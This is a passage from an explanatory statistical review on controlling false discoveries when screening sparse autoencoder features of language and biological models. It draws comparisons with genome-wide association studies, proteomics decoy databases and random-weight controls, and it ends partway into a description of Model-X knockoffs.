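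Feature dictionaries need something similar. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for the language model GPT-2 Small. A broad feature in a small dictionary often splits into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In earlier research, for example, a feature for base64 (a way of writing computer data as text) split into one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text.

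Features can also merge. A small dictionary might have one feature for blue things and another for squares, while a larger one has a single feature for blue squares. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is lower for one active feature than for two. When Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a large dictionary, it split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and German. If an outcome is linked to German text, a screen might well also select the Einstein feature and many others with a German component.

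Counting families avoids the problem noted earlier, in which copies of an obvious feature make a list look better than it is. Suppose a screen selects 20 features, of which 12 respond to the name of one hospital, six respond to mentions of surgery, and two are unrelated flukes. Only 10% of the features are false, but the list contains just four separate findings, and half of those are false.

Splitting also reduces power. Suppose a feature is active in 10% of patients and its link to a disease has a z-score of 6, enough to pass the genome-wide threshold. If a larger dictionary splits it into ten features, each active in 1% of patients, each has a z-score of just under 2. None of the ten passes, and the screen misses a strong effect. Adding up the activations of related features before testing would recover it, provided the researcher forms the groups without looking at the outcome.

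Features are harder to group than variants because a dictionary has no equivalent of position on a chromosome. Leask and colleagues linked features from different dictionaries by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. For a screen, the correlation between activations on the screened data is probably a better measure, since two features with very different directions can still be active in the same patients. With either measure, the number of families depends on a cutoff, which the researcher should fix before looking at the results.

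### Ancestry, hospitals and topics

If a variant is more common in one ancestry group, and a disease is also more common there because of diet, the variant will be associated with the disease in a mixed sample even though it has no effect. A stricter threshold doesn't prevent this, because the association is present in the data and its p-value shrinks as the sample grows. Geneticists deal with this by studying one ancestry group at a time or by adjusting for ancestry, which they can estimate from the genotypes.

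In a feature screen, the hospital that took a scan, the laboratory batch of a sample, or the topic of a text can be a confounder, as ancestry can in a genome-wide association study. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) gives an example from the US Congress. Talk of national parks helps predict a speaker's party, although parks are not a partisan subject, because public land is concentrated in certain states.

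Such an effect can be strong. Suppose 1,000 speeches come from western states, 700 by Republicans and 300 by Democrats, and 20% of each party's speeches mention parks. Another 1,000 come from elsewhere, 300 by Republicans and 700 by Democrats, and 2% of each party's speeches mention parks. Overall, 14.6% of Republican speeches mention parks, against 7.4% of Democratic ones. The p-value for this difference is about 3 in 10 million, so a feature for parks would pass a Bonferroni correction for 16,384 features, even though the two parties mention parks at the same rate within each region.

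Xu and colleagues developed two ways of dealing with this and applied them to a method that picks SAE features with a lasso, a regression that sets most coefficients to zero. Their main method, demeaning, subtracts each group's average from the features and from the outcome. In the parks example it subtracts 20% in the west and 2% elsewhere, which leaves no difference between the parties. Demeaning also gives extra weight to small groups so that large ones do not dominate the results. The other method adds a separate term for each feature in each group, so a feature's coefficient can be positive in one group and negative in another.

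They tested both methods on collections of congressional bill summaries with planted differences, and scored how closely the resulting hypotheses matched those differences. When the relevant topics were rare in one of the two collections, demeaning with reweighting scored 0.73 and the ordinary lasso 0.39. When the differences reversed direction between two time periods, demeaning did not help, but the method with separate terms scored 0.60 against 0.48. Neither method was better in both situations, so a researcher needs some idea of which situation applies.

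There is less evidence from real data. Xu and colleagues applied demeaning with reweighting to congressional speeches and transcripts of mathematics lessons, and asked two experts in each field to rate the hypotheses. Those that only the new method found averaged 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, and those that only the ordinary lasso found averaged 2.5, but there were just five of each. The lesson transcripts illustrate the intended effect. After adjustment for how much time teachers spent managing behaviour, a hypothesis about students explaining concepts to each other replaced one about enforcing compliance.

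Both methods always return as many hypotheses as the researcher requests, so they do not control any error rate. They also adjust only for variables the researcher recorded. Xu and colleagues say that their methods can't correct for a missing variable or turn a hypothesis into a causal claim.

### Features change from one dictionary to the next

Every laboratory can test the same positions in the genome, so if one group reports a variant, another can look it up in its own data. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature is harder to check this way. Its number, such as 8,213, identifies it only within one SAE's dictionary, and an SAE trained again on the same model may not contain it.

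Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on identical data in the same order and varied only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values. They matched each feature to a partner in another SAE's dictionary and called it shared if the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on the partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for the small language model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When they trained nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each still had no counterpart in any of the others.

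Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement than Paulo and Belrose did. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and estimated that a feature had, on average, about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Much of the difference from Paulo and Belrose is probably because Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues used smaller dictionaries and required only the decoder directions to match.

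The type of SAE also affects stability. Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs kept only the 64 largest activations on each input. With a ReLU and a sparsity penalty instead, 81% of features were stable and fewer than 1% were unstable, but the SAE captured less of the model's activity (83% of the variance instead of 89%). Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

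An unstable feature can still have a real association with the outcome. Its direction is fixed once the SAE is trained, so anyone with the same dictionary can test it on new people, and the association may be fully reproducible with that dictionary. Researchers who report a feature should therefore also release the dictionary, because a team that trains its own SAE has no matching feature to test.

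Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs cover much the same region of the activation space, but each run seems to divide it differently. They reproduced this in artificial data, where some of the true features lay in a shared two-dimensional plane. The SAEs recovered the plane, but individual features within it reappeared only about 25% of the time. A test of the whole region might therefore replicate even when tests of single features do not.

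A clear description is weak evidence that a feature will reappear in another dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found well-described features that existed in only one of their dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Hardly any of the features were stable, yet automatic descriptions of them could still score well.

The features found also depend on the size of the dictionary. Leask and colleagues found that 657 of the features in a dictionary of 1,536 had no close match in one of 768, including a feature that responded to the phrase "make sure". Larger dictionaries add new information, and they also split and recombine what smaller ones already contain. The researchers conclude that SAEs do not find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They recommend trying several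 sizes and using whichever suits the task.

This is sensible advice for exploration, but it makes a standard threshold hard to define. Geneticists can share one genome-wide threshold because the genome is finite and the effective number of tests levels off as they measure more variants. Researchers studying model features can always train another dictionary, and nobody has shown that their effective number of tests would also level off.

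### Which came first

People have their genotype from conception, so a disease can't change it. Once geneticists have dealt with ancestry, an association usually means that the variant, or one that accompanies it, affects the disease. (It may do so indirectly, for example through smoking.)

Unlike a genetic variant, a model feature may reflect a consequence of the outcome, because it is computed from an input that the outcome may have affected. If a screen of medical notes finds a feature that predicts diabetes, the feature may respond to the names of diabetes drugs, and that association would replicate in other hospitals. It helps to use only notes written before the diagnosis, as *Glyph* did by testing its features against later diagnoses. However, a doctor who already suspects diabetes may write different notes even before diagnosing it.

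Adjustment is also riskier for model features than for genetic variants. Ancestry comes before both the genotype and the disease, so it is generally safe to adjust for. But if Republicans choose to talk about border security more often than Democrats do, adjusting for the topic of a speech removes a real difference between the parties. Whether to adjust depends on whether the researcher wants to know what the parties talk about or how they talk about it.

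### Tests that nobody reports

A researcher who screens a dictionary of 16,384 features has usually made several other choices too. Suppose the model has 26 layers, each with its own dictionary. There are three ways to pool a feature's activations over an input (the maximum, the mean, and the share of positions where it is active) and two versions of the outcome. The researcher tries every combination of layer, pooling rule and outcome, and publishes the one with the best results.

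| What the researcher searched | Tests | Bonferroni threshold at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One dictionary | 16,384 | 3.1 in 1 million |
| 26 layers | 425,984 | 1.2 in 10 million |
| 26 layers, 3 pooling rules | 1,277,952 | 3.9 in 100 million |
| 26 layers, 3 pooling rules, 2 outcomes | 2,555,904 | 2.0 in 100 million |

The last threshold is stricter than the genome-wide one. If the researcher reports only the final dictionary and corrects for 16,384 tests, the threshold is 156 times too loose. Even with no real effects, the researcher should expect about eight features to pass it somewhere in the search. These would probably come in clusters, because neighbouring layers have similar features and the pooling rules often give similar results.

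For the same reason, the effective number of tests is well below 2.6 million, and Bonferroni is stricter than necessary. Shuffling also solves this problem if each repetition covers the whole search. In each repetition, the researcher shuffles the outcomes, runs all 156 combinations and records the smallest p-value. The researcher has to shuffle the two versions of the outcome together, so that each person keeps a matching pair.

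A choice adds tests if the results for the outcome could have influenced it. Picking the layer where the SAE reconstructs the model's activity best does not add tests, because the outcome plays no part in the decision. Neither does a choice the researcher wrote down in advance. Picking the layer with the largest number of significant features does add tests, even if the other 25 layers never appear in the paper. The same applies to choices of dictionary size, random seed, activation cutoff, covariates, subgroups and rules for excluding data. Collecting more data because the first results were nearly significant also adds tests.

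Some of the tests that need correcting for are never run. A researcher might plot the activations of one feature, notice a difference among women, and test only that. The paper contains one test, but the researcher would also have tested a difference among men or older patients if one had appeared. Nobody can count these possible tests exactly, so the practical remedy is for researchers to confirm the result on data they didn't use to choose the test.

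Correcting for other teams' tests is even harder. If 20 teams screen the same public data set with different dictionaries and each keeps its family-wise error rate at 5%, we would expect about one to report a false finding even if there is nothing to find. Geneticists face this problem too, but their shared threshold at least covers every variant that any team could have tested for a given disease.

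### Genetic association with learned features of the heart

Genetic association studies can also use features that a network has learned. In *Hundreds of cardiac MRI traits derived using 3D diffusion autoencoders*, Ometto, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) started from heart scans of 71,017 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Each scan is a film of one heartbeat in 50 frames. They trained an autoencoder to compress each film into 128 numbers, called latents, and to rebuild the film from them. The statistical problem was similar to that of screening features from a sparse autoencoder, because nobody had specified in advance what any latent should measure. However, there were far fewer latents than a sparse autoencoder has features, and they were not sparse.

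The researchers trained the network five times with different random seeds, which gave 640 latents. They kept the 182 that had a correlation of at least 0.8 with a latent from another run. They chose these without using the genetic data, so the selection added no hidden tests. The 182 were also more heritable on average than the 458 they dropped, which suggests that latents that reappear across runs are more likely to reflect biology.

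Ometto and colleagues then ran 182 genome-wide scans, one per latent, in 47,740 people. At the usual threshold of 5 in 100 million, each scan has about a 5% risk of a false positive, so we would expect about nine false associations across all of them. Dividing that threshold by 182 would have been too strict, because the latents were strongly correlated. They used a formula to estimate the effective number of latents, got 22, and divided the threshold by that instead, which gave about 2.3 in a billion.

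The accuracy of the divisor of 22 is uncertain, because a similar formula was far off for Dudbridge and Gusnanto. Some findings depend on the divisor, such as an association near the gene *HSPA4* with a p-value of about 1 in a billion, which passes with 22 but would fail with 182. Shuffling the people's scans relative to their genotypes and rerunning all 182 analyses would give a better estimate, but would take a lot of computing.

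The abstract reports 89 significant variants at 42 places in the genome, but the 89 are pairs of a latent and a variant, so a variant associated with three latents is counted three times. The scans first produced 95 associations, and 89 remained after the team held the leading variants constant. Merging overlapping signals across latents left 44 separate variants at 42 places. Of these, 37 were already in a public catalogue of genetic associations, most often for heart-related traits, and seven were new. The known variants are a check that the latents capture something real, as the diagnostic wing marks are in the butterfly screen.

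To limit confounding, the main analysis included only people whom the biobank classifies as Caucasian from their DNA. It also adjusted for age, sex, body size, genotyping batch, scanning centre and year. Even without confounding, a latent can be misread. Some of the variants had known links to the lungs or bones, and the researchers attribute this to the parts of the chest visible around the heart in the scans.

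The causal order is clear here, since a person's heart can't change their genotype. It is less clear when the same researchers compare latents with diseases. They included diagnoses from up to five years before the scan, so an unusual latent could result from the disease or its treatment.

Ometto and colleagues tried to replicate the 89 associations in 12,396 other UK Biobank participants, about two-thirds of them from other ancestry groups. Eighty-four went in the same direction as before, and 51 of those also had a p-value below 0.05. If all 89 were false, we would expect about 45 to go in the same direction and about two of those to have a p-value below 0.05. The replication group was only a quarter the size of the original one and much more varied, so many of the other 38 may be real too. But all the scans came from the same biobank and type of scanner, and the researchers say tests in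 other large imaging studies would show how far the results carry over to other scanning protocols.

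## What counts as a false discovery, and the controls that reveal each kind

A false discovery is a selected feature whose null hypothesis is true, so what counts as false depends on which null hypothesis the screen tests. Most screens test only whether a feature is linked to an outcome, but researchers often want to claim more. Suppose a language model reads hospital notes, and a feature labelled "chronic inflammation" is more active in notes about people who later develop heart disease. Researchers would like to claim that the model has learned to recognise chronic inflammation and that this inflammation tends to precede heart disease. That claim can fail in four ways, and each needs its own control.

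| Null hypothesis | Control | Example of a false discovery |
|---|---|---|
| The feature has no link to the outcome | Shuffle the outcome labels | A lucky difference between two groups of patients |
| Training contributed nothing | Repeat the analysis on a network with random weights | A feature that only detects the word "steroid" |
| The feature's name is wrong | Test the name on new examples, including near misses | A feature named "sport" that responds only to tennis |
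| The pattern is not a fact about the world | Run an outside experiment | A quirk of one laboratory's equipment |

An error rate covers only one of these null hypotheses. Suppose a screen selects 100 features at an FDR of 10%, and about 90 of them are linked to the outcome. If a quarter of the names are wrong, only about 68 of the 100 features have both a real link and a correct name. If a paper lists all 100 by name and reports an FDR of 10%, roughly a third of its listed findings are wrong.

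### No link to the outcome

A well-known demonstration of chance findings comes from brain imaging. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to identify their emotions. This type of brain scan consists of about 130,000 small blocks, called voxels, and the usual analysis tests each one for a link to the task. In the salmon's brain, a cluster of voxels passed the test. According to Science News' *Trawling the brain*, no active regions remained after a reanalysis that guarded against chance results.

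A dead fish can't respond to photographs, so any response a brain scan finds in it is a false discovery. Shuffling the labels gives a feature screen the same kind of control. When an analyst randomly reassigns outcomes among patients, any feature that passes the screen does so by chance.

Shuffling the outcome labels freely tests whether a feature is linked to the outcome for any reason, including an uninteresting one. In the earlier example from Congress, 14.6% of Republican speeches and 7.4% of Democratic ones mentioned national parks, but only because more of the Republican speeches came from western states. If an analyst shuffles the party labels freely, both parties average about 11%, and the real difference looks very large by comparison. To test for a link beyond what region explains, the analyst can shuffle labels only among speeches from the same region. The shuffled data then also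 average 14.6% and 7.4%, and the parks feature no longer stands out.

The analyst also needs to shuffle the right units. Suppose 100 patients have ten scans each, and each patient's scans are nearly identical. Shuffling the 1,000 scans one by one treats them as if they came from 1,000 separate patients. This shrinks the standard error to about a third of its true size, so a chance difference that should have a p-value of 0.32 gets one of about 0.002. Shuffling by patient, with each patient's scans kept together, avoids this problem.

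### Estimating the false discovery rate with decoys

Researchers can also use shuffled data to estimate the FDR of a screen, even one without p-values. Proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, has used a similar method since the 2000s. A laboratory cuts the proteins in a sample into short chains called peptides, breaks these up further and measures the masses of the fragments. Software then compares each set of masses with a database of known peptides and reports the best match. It always reports one, even if the true peptide isn't in the database, so many of the matches are wrong.

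To find out how many, researchers add decoys to the database, usually by writing the real sequences backwards. These reversed peptides are almost never present in the sample, so a match to one is an error. If a wrong match is equally likely to fall on a decoy or on a real sequence, the number of decoy matches above a score cutoff estimates the number of wrong matches among the real ones:

$$\text{estimated FDR} = \frac{1 + \text{decoy matches above the cutoff}}{\text{real matches above the cutoff}}$$

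The added 1 makes the estimate slightly cautious and prevents it from ever being zero. With invented but realistic numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Score cutoff | Real matches | Decoy matches | Estimated FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14,000 | 2,100 | 15% |
| 30 | 11,000 | 550 | 5% |
| 40 | 9,000 | 90 | 1% |

Researchers commonly choose the cutoff that gives 1%, here a score of 40.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the decoys. Reversed sequences work fairly well because they have the same lengths and mix of amino acids as real ones. Decoys that look nothing like real peptides would rarely get a high score, so the estimated FDR would be too low.

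A 1% FDR for peptides can also mean a higher FDR for proteins, because correct matches tend to fall on the same abundant proteins while wrong ones scatter across the database. Suppose the 8,910 correct matches in the last row come from 1,200 proteins, and each of the 90 wrong ones points to a different protein that isn't in the sample. The researchers would report 1,290 proteins, of which 90, or 7%, are false.

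To estimate the FDR of a feature screen, an analyst can shuffle the outcome labels, rerun the whole screen and count the features that pass. Suppose 200 of 16,384 features pass with the real labels, and an average of 24 pass over 1,000 shuffles. The estimated FDR is 24/200, or 12%. This estimate tends to be slightly high, because shuffling makes every feature null, including those that are truly associated with the outcome. The method works with any score, including a custom one, as long as the cutoff is the same for the real and the shuffled data. To keep the top fifty features, an analyst would use the fiftieth-highest real score as the cutoff and count how many features reach it in each shuffle.

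The 12% applies only to the link between a feature and the outcome. Estimating how many features are mislabeled, or would have appeared without any training, requires different decoys.

### Nothing learned in training

The findings of a screen meant to extract knowledge from a trained model should depend on the training. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, show how easily an analysis can produce findings from a network that has learned nothing. They gave random weights to BERT, a widely used language model, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple classifier trained on the activations also did better than chance at predicting the sentiment of sentences it had not seen.

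The comparison with the salmon is a little misleading, because the link between these activations and sentiment is probably real. A network with random weights still turns each word into a consistent pattern of numbers, so its activations depend on which words a sentence contains. Reviews that contain "terrible" are mostly negative, and a classifier can learn to use that. Correcting for the number of tests removed the salmon's apparent brain activity, but it wouldn't remove this link, which should appear in new reviews too. Méloux and colleagues themselves say that the salmon result came from a simple oversight and that the problems in interpretability are more fundamental.

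They propose a test that compares the trained network with many random ones. Let $T_{obs}$ be some measure of success on the trained network, such as the accuracy of a classifier, and let $T_1, \dots, T_B$ be the same measure on $B$ networks with random weights. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T_b \ge T_{obs}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer passes at 0.05 only if it beats all 20.

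Méloux and colleagues applied this test to 1,000 film-review sentences. Every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. The later layers came closer, and a test with more random networks might have more power. The middle layers did predict parts of speech, such as noun and verb, significantly better than the random networks. In a third experiment, the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, and the final layers clearly outperformed networks with random weights. This was a harder comparison because the random networks kept the trained model's word vectors, which already contain some geographic information.

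Running this test separately for every SAE feature isn't feasible. With 16,384 features, passing a Bonferroni correction at 0.05 requires a p-value of about 3 in a million, and reaching that would take more than 300,000 random networks, each with its own SAE. A random network also has no counterpart to any particular feature of the trained one. In practice, researchers can only compare summaries, such as the average quality of the features or the number that match a known concept.

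Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a description based on text that activated the feature. Given only the description and a text with some words highlighted, it then judged whether those words were the ones that activated the feature. In the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. When the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation, the scores fell to near chance.

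Part of the explanation may be that text is already sparse, since any passage contains only a few of the possible words. Suppose an input $x$ is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions are different but $z$ is the same, so an SAE could recover the same sparse pattern from either. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, which break this argument. But in small experiments by Heap and colleagues, passing data through a random network with such steps seemed to make the data sparser, if anything.

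The features from the trained and random networks were very different despite their similar average scores. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. In the trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those features respond to more abstract things. In the random networks it stayed low, which suggests that most features responded to one word or a few. The researchers conclude that a high average score for descriptions is not enough to show that SAEs find something extra in trained models, but they explicitly do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra there.

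The result also depends on the model and the data. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest Pythia models, and earlier work on a one-layer language model also found a clear gap. Another study found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues point out that a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be sparse in the way words are. A random network probably does worst when the interesting patterns are furthest from the raw input.

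Whether failing this control matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. If a feature from a random network predicts heart disease in new patients, the prediction is real, and a doctor may not care where it came from. But the researcher has no reason to credit the model with a discovery, and counting words would probably have found the same thing with less computation. A feature can also pass the control without being a true discovery, because a trained model can learn a hospital's billing habits, which a random network has not learned.

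Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a related null hypothesis, that training the SAE contributes nothing. They left the language model unchanged and fixed part of the SAE at random values, or let training change those values only slightly. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 when single features were used to detect known concepts, against 0.72 for fully trained ones.

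Using a partly random SAE as the baseline favors the null hypothesis, though. In one version, each feature direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which lets training determine up to 36% of its squared length. Training also set the other parts of the SAE freely. I expect the gap would be larger if training could not change any part of the baseline.

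Korznikov and colleagues got a more worrying result on artificial data, where they knew the true features. They packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions and made some much more common than others. All four SAE designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. If real dictionaries behave similarly, they may contain no feature for something rare, and a screen for it could instead select an entry that mixes several things.

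*InterPLM* contains one of the clearer uses of a random-weight control. With 4.4 million feature-concept pairs and five activation thresholds for each, Simon and Zou made about 22 million comparisons in each layer of the protein model ESM-2. They did not calculate p-values. They scored each pair with F1, which combines precision and recall:

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

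Precision is the share of the feature's active positions that have the annotation. Recall is the share of annotated regions in which the feature is active at least once. A feature counted as matching a concept if its F1 score was above 0.5 in both the proteins used for the search and the held-out proteins.

A feature is unlikely to reach an F1 above 0.5 by luck, because precision and recall must both exceed one third. If a concept covers 1% of all positions, an unrelated feature has a precision of about 1%, so its F1 is at most about 0.02 even with perfect recall. Repeating the test on held-out proteins makes a fluke even less likely. But the random split probably put close relatives of many proteins in both halves, which makes the held-out proteins a weaker test of whether a feature would work on unfamiliar protein families.

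Up to 2,548 features per layer passed, and they covered up to 143 concepts. Simon and Zou then shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices, trained new SAEs and repeated the analysis. No features matched a biological concept such as a binding site, but hundreds were strongly associated with a single type of amino acid, because amino acids are the model's input and even a scrambled network treats each type consistently. The binding-site detectors therefore depended on what ESM-2 had learned, whereas a glycine detector could appear without that learning.

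Treating the shuffled model's features as decoys gives an estimated FDR close to zero for the biological concepts. This estimate has the same weakness as the one in proteomics. It assumes that a meaningless feature in the trained model is no more likely to match a concept than a feature in the shuffled model, which may not hold because the Pythia results suggest that features of random networks are simpler. Still, a moderate mismatch between the two kinds of features wouldn't explain a difference of 2,548 to zero.

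### A wrong name

A feature can have the wrong name even when its link to an outcome is real and it reflects something the model learned. The name is usually a guess based on the inputs that activate the feature most strongly. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) reports that automatic descriptions tend to be too broad and to ignore that a feature may respond to several different things.

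Whether a test catches an overly broad description depends on its negative examples, the sentences that do not activate the feature. Suppose a feature responds only to tennis and a language model describes it as "sport". If the test consists of 50 sentences about tennis and 50 about cooking, all 100 predictions based on the description are correct. If sentences about football replace the ones about cooking, those 50 predictions are wrong and accuracy falls to 50%. Ma and colleagues therefore look for negative examples that are similar to the activating sentences, and they find that these are better at exposing bad descriptions.

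Descriptions can also be too narrow, and close negatives won't reveal that, so the test also needs examples that activate the feature but don't fit its name. Simon and Zou found three features that matched the Swiss-Prot label for TonB-dependent receptors, a family of barrel-shaped proteins. One was specific to that family, with an F1 of 0.998. The other two scored 0.79 and 0.61 because they responded to barrel-shaped proteins in general. All three pass the 0.5 cutoff, so a table of results could list them under the same name, and anyone who screened them against a disease might link the wrong proteins to it.

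The median correlation of 0.72 for Claude's descriptions of Simon and Zou's features is respectable, but a typical description accounts for about half of the variation in activation. The test proteins covered the full range of activation levels, which makes the task harder than telling strong activation from none. However, the proteins with zero activation were chosen at random, so they probably included few that closely resembled the proteins that activate the feature.

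Swapping descriptions between features would provide decoys for this test. If one barrel feature's description predicts another barrel feature as well as the second feature's own description does, neither description identifies what makes its feature different. Decoys swapped between unrelated features would be much too easy to reject, as random letter strings would be in a peptide database.

A feature can pass some checks even if biologists have no name for what it detects. In *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) combine language-model descriptions and a search of more than 20 annotation sources with one such check, a comparison of protein structures. It tests whether the regions that activate a feature have similar three-dimensional shapes.

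Naming features from databases raises a counting problem like the one described for peptides and proteins. The atlas of Geneformer features mentioned earlier lists the 20 genes with the highest average activation for each feature. Fisher's exact test then checks whether that list overlaps with a known set of genes, such as those in one biological pathway, more than chance would explain. With Benjamini-Hochberg at 0.05, 43,241 of 82,525 features matched at least one set from five databases, and these features had about 340,000 matches in total, or nearly eight each.

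The atlas does not specify which tests the correction covered together, and the meaning of the 5% depends on it.

| Tests corrected together | What the 5% limits | Annotated features that could have only false matches |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of features and gene sets | The false share of the 340,000 matches | Up to about 17,000 (39%) |
| All gene sets, one feature at a time | The chance that a feature with no true match gets any | Up to about 2,100 (5%) |
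| Each database separately, one feature at a time | The same chance, but for each database | Up to about 11,500 (27%) |

In the first row, 5% of the 340,000 matches is 17,000. In the worst case, each of these false matches belongs to a different feature with no true match, and all the true matches belong to the remaining 26,000 features. The FDR for matches would still be 5%, but 39% of the annotated features would have only false annotations. The real figure would probably be well below this, because the databases contain many overlapping gene sets, and a list that matches one by chance will often match its near-duplicates too.

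In the second row, a feature with no true match has at most a 5% chance of getting a false one. About 41,000 such features would produce about 2,100 false annotations. The third row uses five separate corrections, which raises the chance to about 23% if the databases are independent. These figures assume that Benjamini-Hochberg controls the FDR at the chosen level.

An analyst could use decoys to directly estimate the false discovery rate for whole features. The decoys would be thousands of random lists of 20 genes, each as commonly active as the real ones, run through the same analysis. If 10% of the decoys matched at least one gene set, about 4,400 (10%) of the 43,241 annotated features would be false.

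Even a true match may reveal little about the SAE, because many genes are active together in cells, and almost any method that groups genes by their activity will recover parts of known pathways. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* reports significant matches for about 64% of SAE features from another single-cell model, AIDO.Cell, but also for about 34% of the model's raw activations, which makes the 64% less impressive than it would look alone.

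### Not a fact about the world

A model can learn a pattern that exists only in its training data. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* describes features in three models that capture technical signals as well as biological ones. If a laboratory processed most of its cancer samples with one machine and most of its healthy samples with another, a feature that detects the machine would be correlated with cancer. It could pass the shuffled-label test, the random-weight control and a test of its name (if the name is "processed with machine A") and still reveal nothing about cancer. An experiment on samples prepared differently would show that the correlation came from the machine.

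The same applies to a feature that correctly captures which genes are active together. Genes A and B may rise and fall together because A controls B, or because a third gene controls both. In either case, the feature is a true discovery if the claim is only that A and B are active together. To show that A controls B, researchers have to change A and see what happens to B.

Biologists have used CRISPRi, a technique that turns down one chosen gene at a time, on thousands of genes, and the atlas uses their data to test Geneformer's features. The test covered 100 genes, 48 of which produce transcription factors, proteins that control the activity of other genes. For each gene, it compared feature activations in 20 altered cells with those in ordinary cells. Turning down a gene changed at least one feature in 92 of the 100 cases, so Geneformer's features do reflect that the cell was altered. But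 the features that changed matched the genes a transcription factor is known to control for only three of the 48 factors.

Three hits may be no better than chance, since 48 tests at the usual 0.05 level would produce two or three even with no real signal. The atlas also includes SAEs trained on cells from several tissues, in case the original cell line offered too little variety. Their best layer got five hits out of 48, but it was the best of four layers, and the five included none of the original three. A real but weak signal should have produced some overlap.

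Geneformer may still represent some gene regulation despite this result. On average, only two or three features responded to each altered gene, and the list of known targets covers a fraction of the true ones, so a correct response could easily have failed the test. Running the same test on the raw gene measurements from the altered cells would help. If those also matched the known targets for only a few transcription factors, the test would be too weak to show that the model is at fault.

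A companion study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), found slightly better results with another test. It traced how features influence one another inside Geneformer and a second model, scGPT, and compared gene-level predictions with CRISPRi data. The predicted direction of change was right 56.4% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. Kendiukhov takes this as confirmation that the models encode which genes are active together and not which genes control which. Together with the result for transcription factors, this is a good reason not to assume that a model has learned how a regulatory pathway works just because one of its features is annotated with that pathway.

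Gaps in an outside reference can also make a true discovery look false. One of Simon and Zou's features responds to a single position in a short protein pattern called a Nudix box. It was strongly active in one protein that Swiss-Prot does not label as having the pattern, which counted against the feature's precision. Another database, InterPro, does list the pattern for that protein, so the feature was probably right and Swiss-Prot incomplete. A different feature suggests that certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound at sites that Swiss-Prot does not list for them. The researchers say this needs further validation. No database can settle it, so someone would have to test whether the enzymes bind the compound there.

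## Selecting the features that track an outcome

Shuffling the outcome labels gives an estimate of how many selected features are flukes. Some statistical procedures also select the features, with a proven limit on errors. Researchers have tried two of these on SAE features from language models. Enkhbayar used a method that controls the false discovery rate to find features that track whether a film review is positive. The political-opinion paper described earlier, now titled *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025), controls the k-FWER, the probability of $k$ or more false discoveries. Both procedures allow for correlated features, but they test different null hypotheses and rely on different assumptions.

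### Competing against a fake copy

In the earlier example from Congress, speeches that mention national parks come more often from Republicans, but only because more Republicans come from western states. If the dictionary also has features that respond to western places, the parks feature is still linked to party but adds no information about party beyond what the other features provide.

Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, proposed a method called Model-X knockoffs that tests for this added information. For an outcome $Y$ and features $X_1, \dots, X_p$, the null hypothesis for feature $j$ is

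$$Y \perp X_j \mid X_{-j}$$

This means $Y$ is independent of $X_j$ once all the other features, $X_{-j}$, are known. The parks feature satisfies this null hypothesis, so selecting it would be a false discovery.

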